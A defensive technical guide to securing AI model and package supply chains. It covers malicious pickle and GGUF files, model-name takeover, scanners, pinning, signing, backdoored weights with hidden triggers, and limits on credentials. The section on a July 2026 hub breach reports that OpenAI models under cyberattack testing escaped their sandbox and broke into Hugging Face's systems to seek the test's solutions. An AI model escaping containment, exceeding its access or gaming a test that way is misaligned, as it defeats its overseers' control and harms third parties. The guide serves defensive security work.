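| Python files named in `config.json` | Any Python code | Before the weights load | Leave `trust_remote_code` off; otherwise fix `revision` and `code_revision` |
| Start and wrapper scripts | Any code | When the user or application runs them | None; read them first |
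| Chat template | Conditions that add hidden text; Python code if there is no sandbox | At every prompt, and in some programs at loading | A sandboxed Jinja2 engine, and a reviewed template through `--chat-template-file` in llama.cpp |
| Commands in the model's answer | Whatever the user or agent runs | After the answer | Require approval for an agent's commands |

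## Checking a model before using it

Safe loading settings protect a machine only while every program on it uses them. A team has more control if it runs a fixed sequence of checks once on each model and lets its programs load only the copy that passed.

| Step | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the publisher | Imitations and names that a stranger has taken over | Malware from a genuine publisher whose account an attacker controls |
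| 2. Prefer a weights-only format | Code in pickle files | Chat templates, Python files and scripts in the same repository |
| 3. Pin the exact revision | Later changes to the repository | Anything harmful that the revision already contains |
| 4. Scan the files | Recognisable malicious code and hidden data | New techniques and files that the scanner cannot read |
| 5. Load with restrictions | Calls to functions outside a permitted list | Flaws in the loader |
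| 6. Convert to Safetensors | Any later loading of the pickle | Altered weights |
| 7. Store an internal copy | Deletion, takeover or tampering at the source | A model that was already bad when the team copied it |

Restricted loading and conversion matter only for models that come as pickle.

### Who published the model

HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter under `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The account name could have exposed the fake, but reading the page would not have. Following a link from the publisher's own website is safer than searching the hub. According to 黃, in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, the Mir2k account used names of popular models before their official release to attract people who searched for them.

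Even the right name can lead to the wrong files. A model's address on the hub consists of an account name and a model name, such as `AIOrg/Translator_v1`. Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* explains that owners can rename a repository or transfer it to another account. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when an owner deletes an account, anyone can register its name. They describe two ways to exploit this, using an invented company, DentalAI, and its model toothfAIry:

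- DentalAI deletes its account, and programs that request `DentalAI/toothfAIry` get a "not found" error. An attacker registers the name and uploads a model under the same address. The downloads then work again but deliver the attacker's files.
- DentalAI transfers the model to a buyer, Dentalligence, and then deletes its account. Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address, so nothing breaks. When an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model.

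A takeover after a transfer is harder to notice because the programs never fail.

Saraf and Balassiano tested the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face. Both listed models whose original accounts no longer existed. The researchers registered an abandoned account name from each list and uploaded a model that opened a connection to their own server. Deploying these models gave them access to the environment that ran them. On Vertex AI, this was a container with limited permissions. Google now checks its list daily and blocks models whose owners have disappeared.

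The researchers also found reusable names in Kaggle's model catalogue and in thousands of open-source projects. A model's presence in a large company's catalogue is therefore weak evidence of who controls it today. Renamed GitHub accounts create the same problem, but *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026) reports that since 2023 GitHub has permanently retired names with more than 5,000 downloads.

A team can quickly check a model by opening its address in a browser. If it leads to a different account, the team should confirm the transfer with the publisher and put the new address in its code. Saraf and Balassiano advise searching the whole codebase for model names, because the names also appear in default arguments and comments.

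### How common pickle still is

Teams should choose Safetensors or GGUF weights when a publisher offers them. It is hard to tell how often they will have to use pickle instead, because the available counts differ widely. Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories in March 2025, while *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found it in 929 of 10,023 repositories, or 9.3%.

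The 44.9% and 9.3% figures can't be compared directly to measure a decline, because the studies covered different populations. Both set the threshold at about 1,000 monthly downloads, but Kellas and colleagues included repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues included only those created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026. For example, a pickle model from 2022 that people still download counts towards the 44.9% but not the 9.3%.

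The methods also differed. Kellas and colleagues identified pickle files by extension. Qin and colleagues did the same, then checked the files for which Hugging Face had no scan result. This check removed 580 of 10,125 files, too few to explain the gap, so the main reason is probably the age of the repositories.

The 9.3% suggests that most publishers of new models avoid pickle, but it is a poor guide to what people download. In March 2025, repositories containing pickle files had 2.1 billion downloads a month, about 400 million of them from repositories with no Safetensors copy. Kellas and colleagues had counted repeatedly since 2023 and found that the downloads were still rising. Large companies also still publish new pickle files. The most popular one in the newer sample came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

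### Pinning the revision

Model repositories on the hub use Git, which gives each saved version of a repository an identifier computed from its contents and history. Recording this identifier in the code makes every download use the same version:

```python
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "AIOrg/Translator_v1",
    revision="<full commit identifier>",
    use_safetensors=True,
)
```

The call that loads the tokenizer needs its own `revision` argument. A branch name such as `main` does not pin a version, because it always points to the latest one.

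Pinning keeps out late changes like Mir2k's chat template. It also protects against an attacker who takes over the account name, because the attacker's repository will not contain a malicious version with the recorded identifier. The download normally fails, and the team should find out why before changing the pin.

Pinning can help even when the loading library has a flaw. In 2026 the security company Zafran found flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, that let a repository run its own Python code even when the user had not allowed remote code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains that Diffusers checked the configuration file in one request and downloaded the repository in another. An attacker who changed the configuration in the 0.3 seconds between them could get code past the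 check. The owner of a popular repository could briefly publish a harmful configuration, undo it, and still reach some of the people downloading at that time. With a pinned commit, both requests fetch the same version, so this attack should fail.

Pinning would not have stopped another of these flaws, in which the check missed a file with a particular name. The Hacker News' *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code* (2026) reports that Diffusers 0.38.0, released in May 2026, fixes the flaws. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, and Hugging Face has acknowledged it.

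Before adopting a newer revision, a team should look at what changed and repeat the remaining checks. If the chat template changed but the weights did not, the team should read the new template carefully.

### Scanning the files

A model scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and checks which functions the file would import. ModelScan compares these with a list of dangerous functions, while Fickling reports any that are not on a list of safe ones. Hugging Face uses PickleScan, which has both kinds of list, and labels each file on its hub "safe", "caution" or "unsafe".

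A function's name is often not enough to tell whether a file is malicious. Models made with Ultralytics' YOLO software use `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name, to rebuild the component that detects objects. An attacker could use the same function to fetch something dangerous. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in the sample of new repositories and found them harmless. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models.

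Scanners also miss files that they cannot unpack. The two models that ReversingLabs reported in February 2025 probably escaped PickleScan because of their unusual archive format, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Exploit Novel Attack Technique*. Qin and colleagues tested seven malicious files with uncommon packaging, and ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling could not analyse any of them. A team should therefore treat a scan that ends in an error as a failed check.

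DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, avoids this problem by letting the machine-learning framework find the pickle as it would during normal loading. DITTO then steps through the pickle's instructions, recording the risky ones instead of executing them. It passes the relevant part of the record to a language model, which judges whether the file is just rebuilding a model or doing something else. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the other scanners.

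GGUF files need a different tool because they contain no pickle. Düzgün, who found the five malicious GGUF models, released a tool called GGUF Radar. According to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), it looks for hidden programs and suspicious template instructions without running the model, and it can write a cleaned copy with the original weights. Someone still has to read any Python files in the repository.

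### Restricted loading, conversion and storage

If only a pickle is available, the team should load it with PyTorch's restricted loader. The loader permits the same list of functions for every model, so it also rejects harmless files from libraries that need other functions. Users can add functions to the list, but they have to judge whether each one is safe.

PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, reads each library's source code to work out which classes and functions a saved model could need, and makes a separate list that permits only those. This takes a median of 14 seconds per library. If a file refers to anything else, PickleBall inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. Leftovers such as training settings therefore do not always prevent a model from loading.

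A team can then convert the model, so that it never has to load the pickle again:

1. Copy the pinned files into a disposable container without network access or credentials.
2. Load the pickle there, with restrictions if the model allows it.
3. Save only the tensors as a Safetensors file.
4. Load the new file outside the container and compare its answers with examples from the publisher.
5. Delete the container and record the new file's hash.

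If the pickle is malicious and loads without restrictions, its code will run in the container and could change the weights before the team saves them, but it cannot put code in the Safetensors file. Conversion drops everything except the weights, so the team needs to get the model's architecture from a library it trusts.

Finally, the team should keep the approved files in its own storage, together with their original address, revision, hashes and scan results. Production machines should load models only from there. The machines then keep working if the publisher deletes the model, and nobody can change the files by taking over the publisher's name or breaking into the hub. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Hugging Face had such a break-in in July 2026, when OpenAI's models breached its production systems through the software that processes datasets.

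An automatic mirror stores whatever a program requests, including models nobody has checked, so it does not replace checking. The team also has to follow reports about the models it stores, because its copies remain when the hub removes a model.

### How the defences performed in tests

The published results come from very different tests, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

| Defence | Test set | Harmless models rejected or flagged | Malicious models missed |
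|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 1,426 popular repositories with only pickle models | At least one model in 15.4% of repositories | Not tested |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 252 harmless and 84 malicious models | 95 (37.7%) | 0 |
| PickleBall | Same 336 models | 51 (20.2%) | 0 |
| ModelScan | Same 336 models | 16 (6.3%) | 9 (10.7%) |
| PickleScan | 706 harmless models that Hugging Face had not scanned or had labelled "unsafe" | 177 (25.1%) | Not applicable |
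| PickleScan | 959 harmless and 92 malicious models | 28.7% of those it could scan | None of those it could scan |
| DITTO | Same 1,051 models | 7 (0.7%), average of three runs | 0 |

Kellas and colleagues calculated the 15.4% figure by listing the functions that each pickle imports and comparing them with PyTorch's permitted list, without loading any models. They counted a repository if even one of its models needed a function that was not on the list.

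The PickleBall evaluation loaded each of the 252 harmless models, which came from 16 libraries, and ran it on a test input. PyTorch's loader accepted every model from twelve of the libraries and none from the other four: flair, PyAnnote (a library for audio) and two versions of YOLO. PickleBall loaded 46 of the 95 models from those four libraries, but failed on two that PyTorch's loader accepted. Its overall success rate of 79.8% therefore depends heavily on how many YOLO models the test included. A team that uses only mainstream text models may gain nothing from PickleBall. PickleBall also needed manual changes to the source code of five of the libraries before it could analyse them.

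The malicious models are not varied enough for a test of this kind. Existing scanners had found 82 of the 84, so the set contains few attacks that scanners miss. Qin and colleagues also concluded that one of the 84 was harmless.

PickleScan's 25.1% false-alarm rate comes from files that Hugging Face had either failed to scan or labelled "unsafe", so the rate for ordinary models is probably lower. But 2,998 (34%) of the 8,859 pickle files with a scan result in the sample of new repositories had the hub's milder "caution" label.

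DITTO's result is much better, but Qin and colleagues built both the scanner and the benchmark. DITTO missed none of the 92 malicious models, but its true miss rate could still be about 3%, even if future attacks resemble those in the test. Its accuracy also depends heavily on which language model it uses. The standard version uses DeepSeek V4 Flash. With GPT-4.1 nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, most of them harmless demonstrations of an attack, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. An attacker could also hide text in a file to persuade the language model that the file is safe. DITTO still detected the attack when Qin and colleagues tried this, but they acknowledge that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

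### False alarms when malicious models are rare

A scanner with a low false-alarm rate can still produce mostly false alarms if few models are malicious. Suppose one model in 1,000 is malicious and the scanner catches all of them. Among 100,000 models, 100 are malicious and 99,900 are harmless. If the scanner wrongly flags more than 100 of the harmless models, or about 0.1% of them, most of its alarms will be false.

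- At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, the scanner flags about 699 harmless models, or seven for each malicious one.
- At PickleScan's rate of 25.1%, it flags about 25,075 harmless models, or 251 for each malicious one.

About one in eight alerts from the better scanner would therefore be correct, compared with about one in 250 from the other.

The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and malicious models may be much rarer. If pickle models were malicious as rarely as the GGUF repositories that Düzgün scanned (about one in 45,000), even a 0.7% false-positive rate would produce more than 300 false alarms for each malicious model caught.

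False alarms affect a company that scans the whole hub much more than a team that adopts a few models. A team that checks 20 pickle models a year would get about five false alarms a year at a false-positive rate of 25.1%, and one every seven years at 0.7%. But each alarm can take a lot of work to investigate. To clear one flair model that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged, Kellas and colleagues had to review its operations and then read the library's source code. People who regularly get false alarms may start to ignore all alarms, including the rare real one. Looking for a Safetensors version is often quicker than investigating the alarm.

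### Flagged models in public code

Few projects seem to check models in their code. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories.

A flagged model is not necessarily malicious. The list includes `Ultralytics/YOLO11`, which DITTO judged harmless, and the model with the most references is one Hugging Face made to test its own software. A program that references a flagged model may also not load it, or may load a different file from the same repository.

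Nguyen and colleagues then searched 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 of the repositories for recurring ways of using the flagged models. Some programs passed the model's name straight to a loading function, and others first stored it in a variable or sent it through a function of their own. Some loaded the model only under certain conditions, such as when no saved copy existed. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the file's hash or origin.

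The search would have missed checks that only a few projects perform or that teams make outside their Python code. A related finding by Nguyen and colleagues, that 553 of 554 relevant loading operations lacked the appropriate protection, is less convincing because they counted calls to `torch.load` that omit the `weights_only` option, although these now use the restricted loader by default. The 48 operations in which developers had explicitly allowed remote code for a flagged model are more worrying.

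Flagged models also spread through fine-tuning. One sentiment classifier had 24 fine-tuned descendants, and only four had moved to Safetensors. A team that chooses a fine-tuned model should check its file format even if the base model is available in a safer one.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

An attacker can also make a model misbehave without putting any code in its files. In poisoned training, the attacker adds examples that pair a chosen phrase with a harmful response, and training adjusts the weights until the model gives that response whenever the phrase appears. The finished file has the same tensors, in the same sizes, as a clean model's file. Only the weight values differ, and nobody knows in advance what a clean model's values should be.

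The checks in this section cannot detect poisoned weights. Scanners and restricted loaders examine the functions that a file calls, and poisoning the weights adds no function calls. Converting the file copies the harmful numbers exactly. Pinning a revision or checking a hash ensures that the weights are unchanged, even if they were already poisoned. Kellas and colleagues explicitly exclude altered weights from the attacks that PickleBall addresses, and Qin and colleagues limit DITTO to attacks during loading. The "backdoor" category in Protect AI's list refers to changes in a model's structure rather than its weights, and those changes add operations that a scanner can read.

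Testing the model's answers is unlikely to reveal the trigger either. If the trigger is a sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possibilities, and trying a million per second would take around ten billion years. Teams can test the model on their own tasks, but good results do not rule out a hidden trigger.

The publisher's identity matters even for a Safetensors file that passes every other check. A team should prefer publishers that document their training data and methods. It should also avoid giving an agent permissions that would be dangerous if an attacker controlled the model's answers.

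## Verifying where packages and models came from

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since somebody recorded the hash, but not who made the file or what source code went into it. An outsider can check the source code by rebuilding the package from the public code and comparing the result with the published file. Alternatively, the build pipeline can sign a record of its work, called a provenance attestation, for users to check. Trained model weights are harder to verify because people usually cannot rebuild them exactly.

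### Rebuilding a package as a check

Rebuilding exposes code that an attacker added between the public source and the published file. In the first Ultralytics compromise, the malicious code entered through the build cache and never appeared in the repository, so a clean build of the same source would have produced a different package.

To rebuild a package, a person needs to know the commit, build tools and commands its maintainers used. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, call a package verifiable if an outsider can recover these details from public information and reproduce an equivalent file. Debian and Nix build packages on their own servers and record the details. PyPI accepts files that maintainers built elsewhere, so it has no complete record of how they were built.

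Solarin and colleagues wrote a program that tries to verify packages without human help. They studied 34,005 packages from PyPI, npm, crates.io (the index for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby). The program works in three steps:

1. It looks for the source commit in the package's attestation or, for Rust, in a file inside the package. If it finds none, it looks for a Git tag that matches the version number, then searches commits from seven days before the upload to two days after it for that number. As a last resort, it takes the latest commit before the upload.
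2. It installs the build tools listed in the project's files and runs the standard build command, which is `python -m build` for Python. It does not rerun the maintainers' own pipeline, because an attacker may have tampered with that.
3. It compares the new file with the published one. The two may match byte for byte, contain identical files in slightly different archives, or differ only in items that never run, such as documentation.

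Depending on the index, roughly 53% to 87% of the completed rebuilds matched at one of these levels. That is about twice as many packages as OSS Rebuild, a Google service with the same purpose, could verify. These percentages leave out rebuilds that never finished and packages without a usable link to a source repository, which made up 14.7% to 42.4% of each index, so the share of all packages that matched is lower. Among packages with a usable link, finding the right commit was the main obstacle. Packages with compiled code, many of which AI projects depend on, were also hard to match.

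A mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. Between 13% and 47% of completed rebuilds did not match, and Solarin and colleagues trace most of these to unpinned build tools, pipeline-generated files, and maintainers' edits during the release. Somebody has to read the differences to rule out malware, and a small team can't do that for hundreds of packages. The check makes more sense for a package index or a security company, which can do the work once for everyone. Rebuilding also cannot detect malicious code already in the public repository, because a faithful rebuild would include it.

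### How a pipeline signs a release

Python packages used to carry PGP signatures, which required each maintainer to protect a private key for years and users to work out which key was the right one. PyPI dropped PGP signatures. It now accepts attestations in the format defined by the PEP 740 standard (PyPI, 2024).

Maintainers have no keys to manage under the new method. It relies on trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named pipeline, and on Sigstore, a public service for signing software. A release from GitHub Actions goes like this:

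1. The maintainer registers the project's repository and its release workflow (the file that describes the automated job) on PyPI. This happens only once.
2. When the release job runs, GitHub gives it a short-lived identity token that contains the names of the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag.
3. The job creates a temporary pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking. It sends the public key and the identity token to Sigstore, which returns a certificate that links the key to the workflow. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
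4. The job signs a statement containing the package file's name and hash, then discards the private key.
5. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature and the time.
6. The job uses its identity to get a short-lived upload token from PyPI and uploads the package with the attestation. PyPI checks that the attestation matches the registered publisher.

The log is necessary because the certificate has almost always expired by the time a user checks the signature. The log's timestamp shows that the job signed the file while the certificate was still valid. Maintainers can also search the log for unfamiliar signatures made in their project's name.

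The project behind the ONNX model format publishes instructions for checking its packages:

```
pypi-attestations verify pypi \
  --repository <address of the onnx/onnx repository> \
  pypi:onnx-1.20.1-cp313-cp313t-win_amd64.whl
```

According to ONNX, if the command succeeds, the file is unchanged, ONNX's own pipeline built and published it, and the signature is in the public log. The user has to supply the repository's address, so someone who copies it from a fake project's page will successfully verify the fake.

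This attestation shows which workflow published a file. A fuller record follows SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework for protecting builds. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, a SLSA record shows the repository and commit, details of the workflow, and how it built the file. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) notes that it can also include the build's parameters, its environment variables and the hashes of its dependencies.

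SLSA grades builds by how hard it would be to forge such a record:

| Build level | What the publisher must provide | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit |
| 2 | A record that a hosted build service created and signed | Changes to the package or the record after the build |
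| 3 | The same, from a service that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own steps | Tampering by another job, or by malicious code inside the build |

Level 3 forbids one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses, as happened in the Ultralytics attack. The levels apply only to the build, so a package full of security flaws can still come from a level 3 build.

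### Who signs and who checks

The share of packages with attestations depends heavily on the counting method. PyPI (2025) reports that more than 50,000 projects use trusted publishing and that 17% of the files uploaded in 2025 had an attestation. Solarin and colleagues found attestations for only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages' latest releases, depending on the index. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that 40% of the PyPI packages in its samples had at least one attested release.

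PyPI's figure is based on files, and active projects upload many of them. Solarin and colleagues counted every package once, including abandoned ones last released before attestations existed. Santos-Grueiro included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024 and deliberately chose many popular ones. A team that mostly uses well-maintained packages can therefore expect the share with signed records to be closer to 40%, which still leaves more than half without one.

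Few users benefit from the signatures so far. As of May 2026, neither pip nor uv checked attestations during installation, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*. Both would therefore install a package whose attestation was missing or came from an unexpected publisher.

Lock files offer a partial substitute. The `pylock.toml` format has a field for the publisher of each file. The snarky.ca article *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* gives the example of version 26.0 of the `packaging` library, whose publisher is the `pypa/packaging` repository on GitHub. If an update lists a different repository, a reviewer can see the change next to the new version number and hash. Pip and uv do not check the field, so the team has to look for such changes itself or write a script to do so.

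Since November 2025, the JavaScript installer pnpm has had an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker publishing evidence than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro tried it on the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, and 16 failed to install. Fourteen of those failures were caused by one release of `semver`, a library for comparing version numbers. Its maintainers had published a security fix for an old version by hand, without the usual attestation. Among 997 recently updated packages, 7.6% failed to install.

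Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed past attacks that used stolen credentials. pnpm's setting flagged 17 malicious releases, but he concluded that the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence and get 15 of them through. The setting also can't help with a package that never had attestations. In a wider count of npm malware reports, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had earlier evidence to compare with. A strict one-day cooldown kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in the reconstructions, so a team that has time for only one of these measures should choose the cooldown.

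A script that compares publishers should ignore the branch or tag in the certificate. Each release usually has a new tag, so comparing the full identity raised an alert for 75.8% of the packages with at least two signed releases. Comparing only the repository and the workflow file avoids most of this noise.

### When an attacker controls the pipeline

A missing attestation can be a sign of a stolen password or token, because the attacker uploads the package without going through the project's pipeline. PyPI's investigators recognised the second wave of Ultralytics releases this way. But users will notice that an attestation is missing only if they expect one. PyPI reports that LiteLLM and `telnyx` adopted trusted publishing only after the attacks of March 2026. Their malicious releases would therefore not have stood out for lacking an attestation.

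A tool can also miss a malicious release if it compares that release only with others in the same version line. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library for web requests. One was 0.30.4, a release for users who had stayed on an old version. The genuine 0.30.3 had come from the same account, and Santos-Grueiro reports that a tool comparing 0.30.4 only with its own line of releases would pass it.

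An attacker inside the pipeline has a much easier time because the pipeline will sign whatever it builds. Cesarano and Monperrus warn about this, but their example, LiteLLM's compromise in early 2026, does not fit because those attackers bypassed the pipeline with a stolen token. LiteLLM's second compromise, in October, fits much better because the project's own pipeline signed the malware. A user who checked that the release came from LiteLLM's registered publisher would probably have accepted it. The same may be true of Microsoft's `agent-framework`, whose malicious releases also came from the official publisher.

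The altered job behind the October release took its source code from the lookalike repository `Berri-AI/litellm`. A SLSA record listing every source the job used could have exposed the release because it would have contained the false name, while a plain publishing attestation covers only the workflow that ran. An independent rebuild from the real 1.107.0 tag would also have caught the malware, because the source code under that tag was clean. Either check would have had to run automatically to help, since the release was on PyPI for less than two hours.

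Signed records also make the clean-up easier. They tie each release to a particular workflow run, so investigators can tell which releases came from a compromised pipeline and which ones somebody uploaded with a stolen token.

### Signing a whole model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed a similar method for models with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, introduced a tool that handles models of any format and size. It hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A publisher can sign through Sigstore or, if it does not want an entry in a public log, with its own certificate or key pair.

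To check the model, a user runs the tool with the folder, the signature and the expected signer's identity. The check fails if any listed file has changed or disappeared. Signing the whole folder matters because files other than the weights can also pose risks. When Mir2k changed its chat templates, for example, a signature on the weights file alone would still have matched.

A signature mainly protects against somebody altering a trustworthy publisher's model on its way to the user. It would not have protected people who trusted the Mir2k account, because the account's owner could have signed the malicious template. It also does not show which data or code went into the training.

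NVIDIA signs each version of the models in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes work to add signatures to Google's Kaggle. For any other model, the user has to find out whether the publisher provides a signature and which identity it signs with.

### Why nobody can rebuild trained weights

If a publisher released its training code and data, an outsider could in theory train the model again and compare the weights with the published ones. In practice the weights would almost certainly differ even without tampering, partly because computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

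The numbers 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 can be stored in the common 32-bit floating-point format, which keeps about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, this format can represent only every eighth whole number.

- (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

In the second line, the exact value in the brackets is −99,999,999. The computer has to round it to −100,000,000, so the 1 disappears. Differences in real models are usually in the last digits and much smaller than this.

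A GPU adds up thousands of numbers by splitting them among its processing units. In some operations, each unit adds its part to a running total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition can change between runs and slightly alter the rounded result. Training on several GPUs involves further sums across machines, and a different number of GPUs groups the terms differently. Because each training step starts from the previous step's weights, Cesarano and Monperrus point out, these tiny differences compound over millions of steps, and two runs on the same equipment produce different weights.

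A finished model can also give different answers to the same question. A server usually processes requests from several users in a batch, and the batch size affects how the GPU divides the calculation. The scores for the possible next words can therefore vary slightly depending on how busy the server is. If two words have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

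Seeds solve only part of this. A seed is the starting number for a program's random number generator, so fixing it fixes the initial weights, the order of the training examples and any other random choices, but not the order of additions. A separate PyTorch setting, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, selects routines that always add in the same order and stops with an error if an operation has none. According to PyTorch's documentation, these routines are often slower, and results can still differ between PyTorch versions and types of hardware.

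In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured how much slower a model runs when its answers are made reproducible. It first sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a large Qwen model, with the random choice of words turned off, and received 80 different answers. After it rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller Qwen model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, which the company then improved to 42 seconds. A slowdown of 60% or more is acceptable for an audit but a significant drawback for a busy service.

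Reproducing a model through deterministic training would require the same hardware and software versions and all of the training data. It would cost as much as the original training, so hardly anyone could do it for a large model.

Cesarano and Monperrus describe a verifiability gap in model training. Suppose an attacker breaks into a company's training cluster and produces a model with a hidden trigger. The cluster signs the weights as usual, so the attestation is valid. An outsider who retrains the model gets different weights, but this would also happen if the original run were honest, so the mismatch is not evidence of tampering. They argue that SLSA records do not close the gap because users still have to trust whoever signed the record.

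One suggestion is to separate the steps that can be repeated exactly from those that cannot. Preparing the data, converting the file format and quantizing the weights should give the same result each time, so ordinary hashes can check them. Only the training step would then depend on a signed record. A team can already apply this idea to quantized models published by third parties by quantizing the original weights itself, with the same tool version and settings, and comparing the resulting numbers with the download. If they match, the third party made no other changes to the weights, although the team still has to read the chat template separately.

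Other proposals are further from practical use. An auditor could repeat the training several times and test whether the published model falls within the normal variation between runs, or the processor could sign a record of what it ran. Cesarano and Monperrus say neither exists yet at the scale of the largest training runs.

### When the model hub is breached

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to look for the test's solutions. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates their entry to 11 July and the end of their access to 13 July. Such a breach is especially worrying for a model hub because an intruder who could replace files on the server might reach every user who downloads them.

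Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports no evidence that the intruders tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that run on the site). noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes the company's fuller account of 27 July. The intruders had gained write access to some of the company's source code through a GitHub app, but investigators found no unauthorised commits or workflow changes, and the published container images and packages matched their expected digests.

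The evidence against tampering is somewhat weaker for models than for packages. Hugging Face compared its packages with known digests, but for models it reports only that it found no evidence of tampering. The confirmed write access was to the company's own software, so an altered model is unlikely. However, these findings come from Hugging Face and the specialists it hired, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* found no outside investigation published by 16 August.

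Pinning a model's revision protects better against a dishonest publisher than against a breach of the hub. If a publisher alters the files, the new version gets a different commit identifier, so the pin still refers to the original. But an intruder who controls the hub's servers could send different files when the team requests the pinned revision. The team could detect this by comparing the files' hash with one it recorded earlier and stored elsewhere.

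Somebody who first downloads a model during a breach has no earlier hash to compare against. They can compare the files with a copy a colleague downloaded before the breach, or look for hashes on the publisher's own website. A model signature also works, because the intruder cannot sign as the publisher without taking over the publisher's signing identity. The intruder could delete the signature, though, so a missing signature on a model that normally has one should count as a failed check.

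A team that loads models only from its own storage can keep its services running during such a breach and postpone new downloads until the hub finishes investigating.

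## Limiting and cleaning up a compromise

A team can lock its packages, wait a week before updating and check signatures, and still install malware that nobody has discovered yet. The damage depends on what data the malicious code can read and where it can send that data, and a team can restrict both in advance. The order of the clean-up steps matters because some natural first steps, such as using pip to check which version is installed, can run the malware again.

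### Fewer secrets, for less time

The stealer in Microsoft's `agent-framework` package read the environment variables of up to 300 other processes, according to Help Net Security. A compromised package can therefore expose passwords used by other programs on the same machine.

A team can split a build pipeline into two jobs on separate machines. The first installs the dependencies, runs the tests and builds the package, and has no credentials. The second publishes the finished file without installing the project's dependencies or restoring a shared cache. LiteLLM's pipeline did not separate these jobs in March 2026.

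Training jobs often get more access than they need. Someone can download the model in advance with a token that the job never receives. The job then needs only read access to its data and write access to one folder for checkpoints.

The remaining credentials should expire quickly. PyPI points out that an attacker can use a stolen long-lived token much later if nobody notices the theft, whereas a short-lived one soon stops working. Eric Paulsen of Coder recommends that build credentials expire within an hour. Under that limit, the Amazon credentials stolen through LiteLLM in October would have expired before the attackers tested them.

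Credential expiry does not help against malware that uses a credential immediately. StepSecurity reports that in an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, the attacker took an identity token from the memory of a running build job and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. PyPI recommends making the publishing job wait for a person's approval, which would interrupt this kind of automatic attack. But an attacker who steals an approver's token can approve the release, as LiteLLM's attacker did in October.

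### Blocking outbound connections

Malware that steals data also has to send it somewhere. A firewall or proxy can block outbound connections to any address not on an approved list. A training job usually needs to reach only its data store, the company's package mirror and perhaps a service that records experiments. The `agent-framework` stealer sent everything in a single request to webhook.site, a public service for receiving test messages. Few teams would have that address on their list.

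Blocking outbound connections can also stop an attack before anything is stolen. Attackers put 14 lines of code into three versions of Microsoft's Python package for Azure Durable Functions, a tool for long-running cloud jobs. StepSecurity found that those lines only downloaded and started a much larger program, which did the stealing. On a machine that could not reach the attackers' server, the download would have failed and the larger program would not have run.

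Stolen data can still leave through destinations on the approved list, because attackers use ordinary services too. OSV's *MAL-2026-5299* (2026), an entry on the malicious package `pantheon-agents`, suggests that the package sent stolen data out through GitHub, which many build machines have to reach. The credential stealer that JFrog found in a fake Llama model saved its results to a Hugging Face repository. A team that keeps its own copies of packages and models can remove the public hubs from the list for most jobs.

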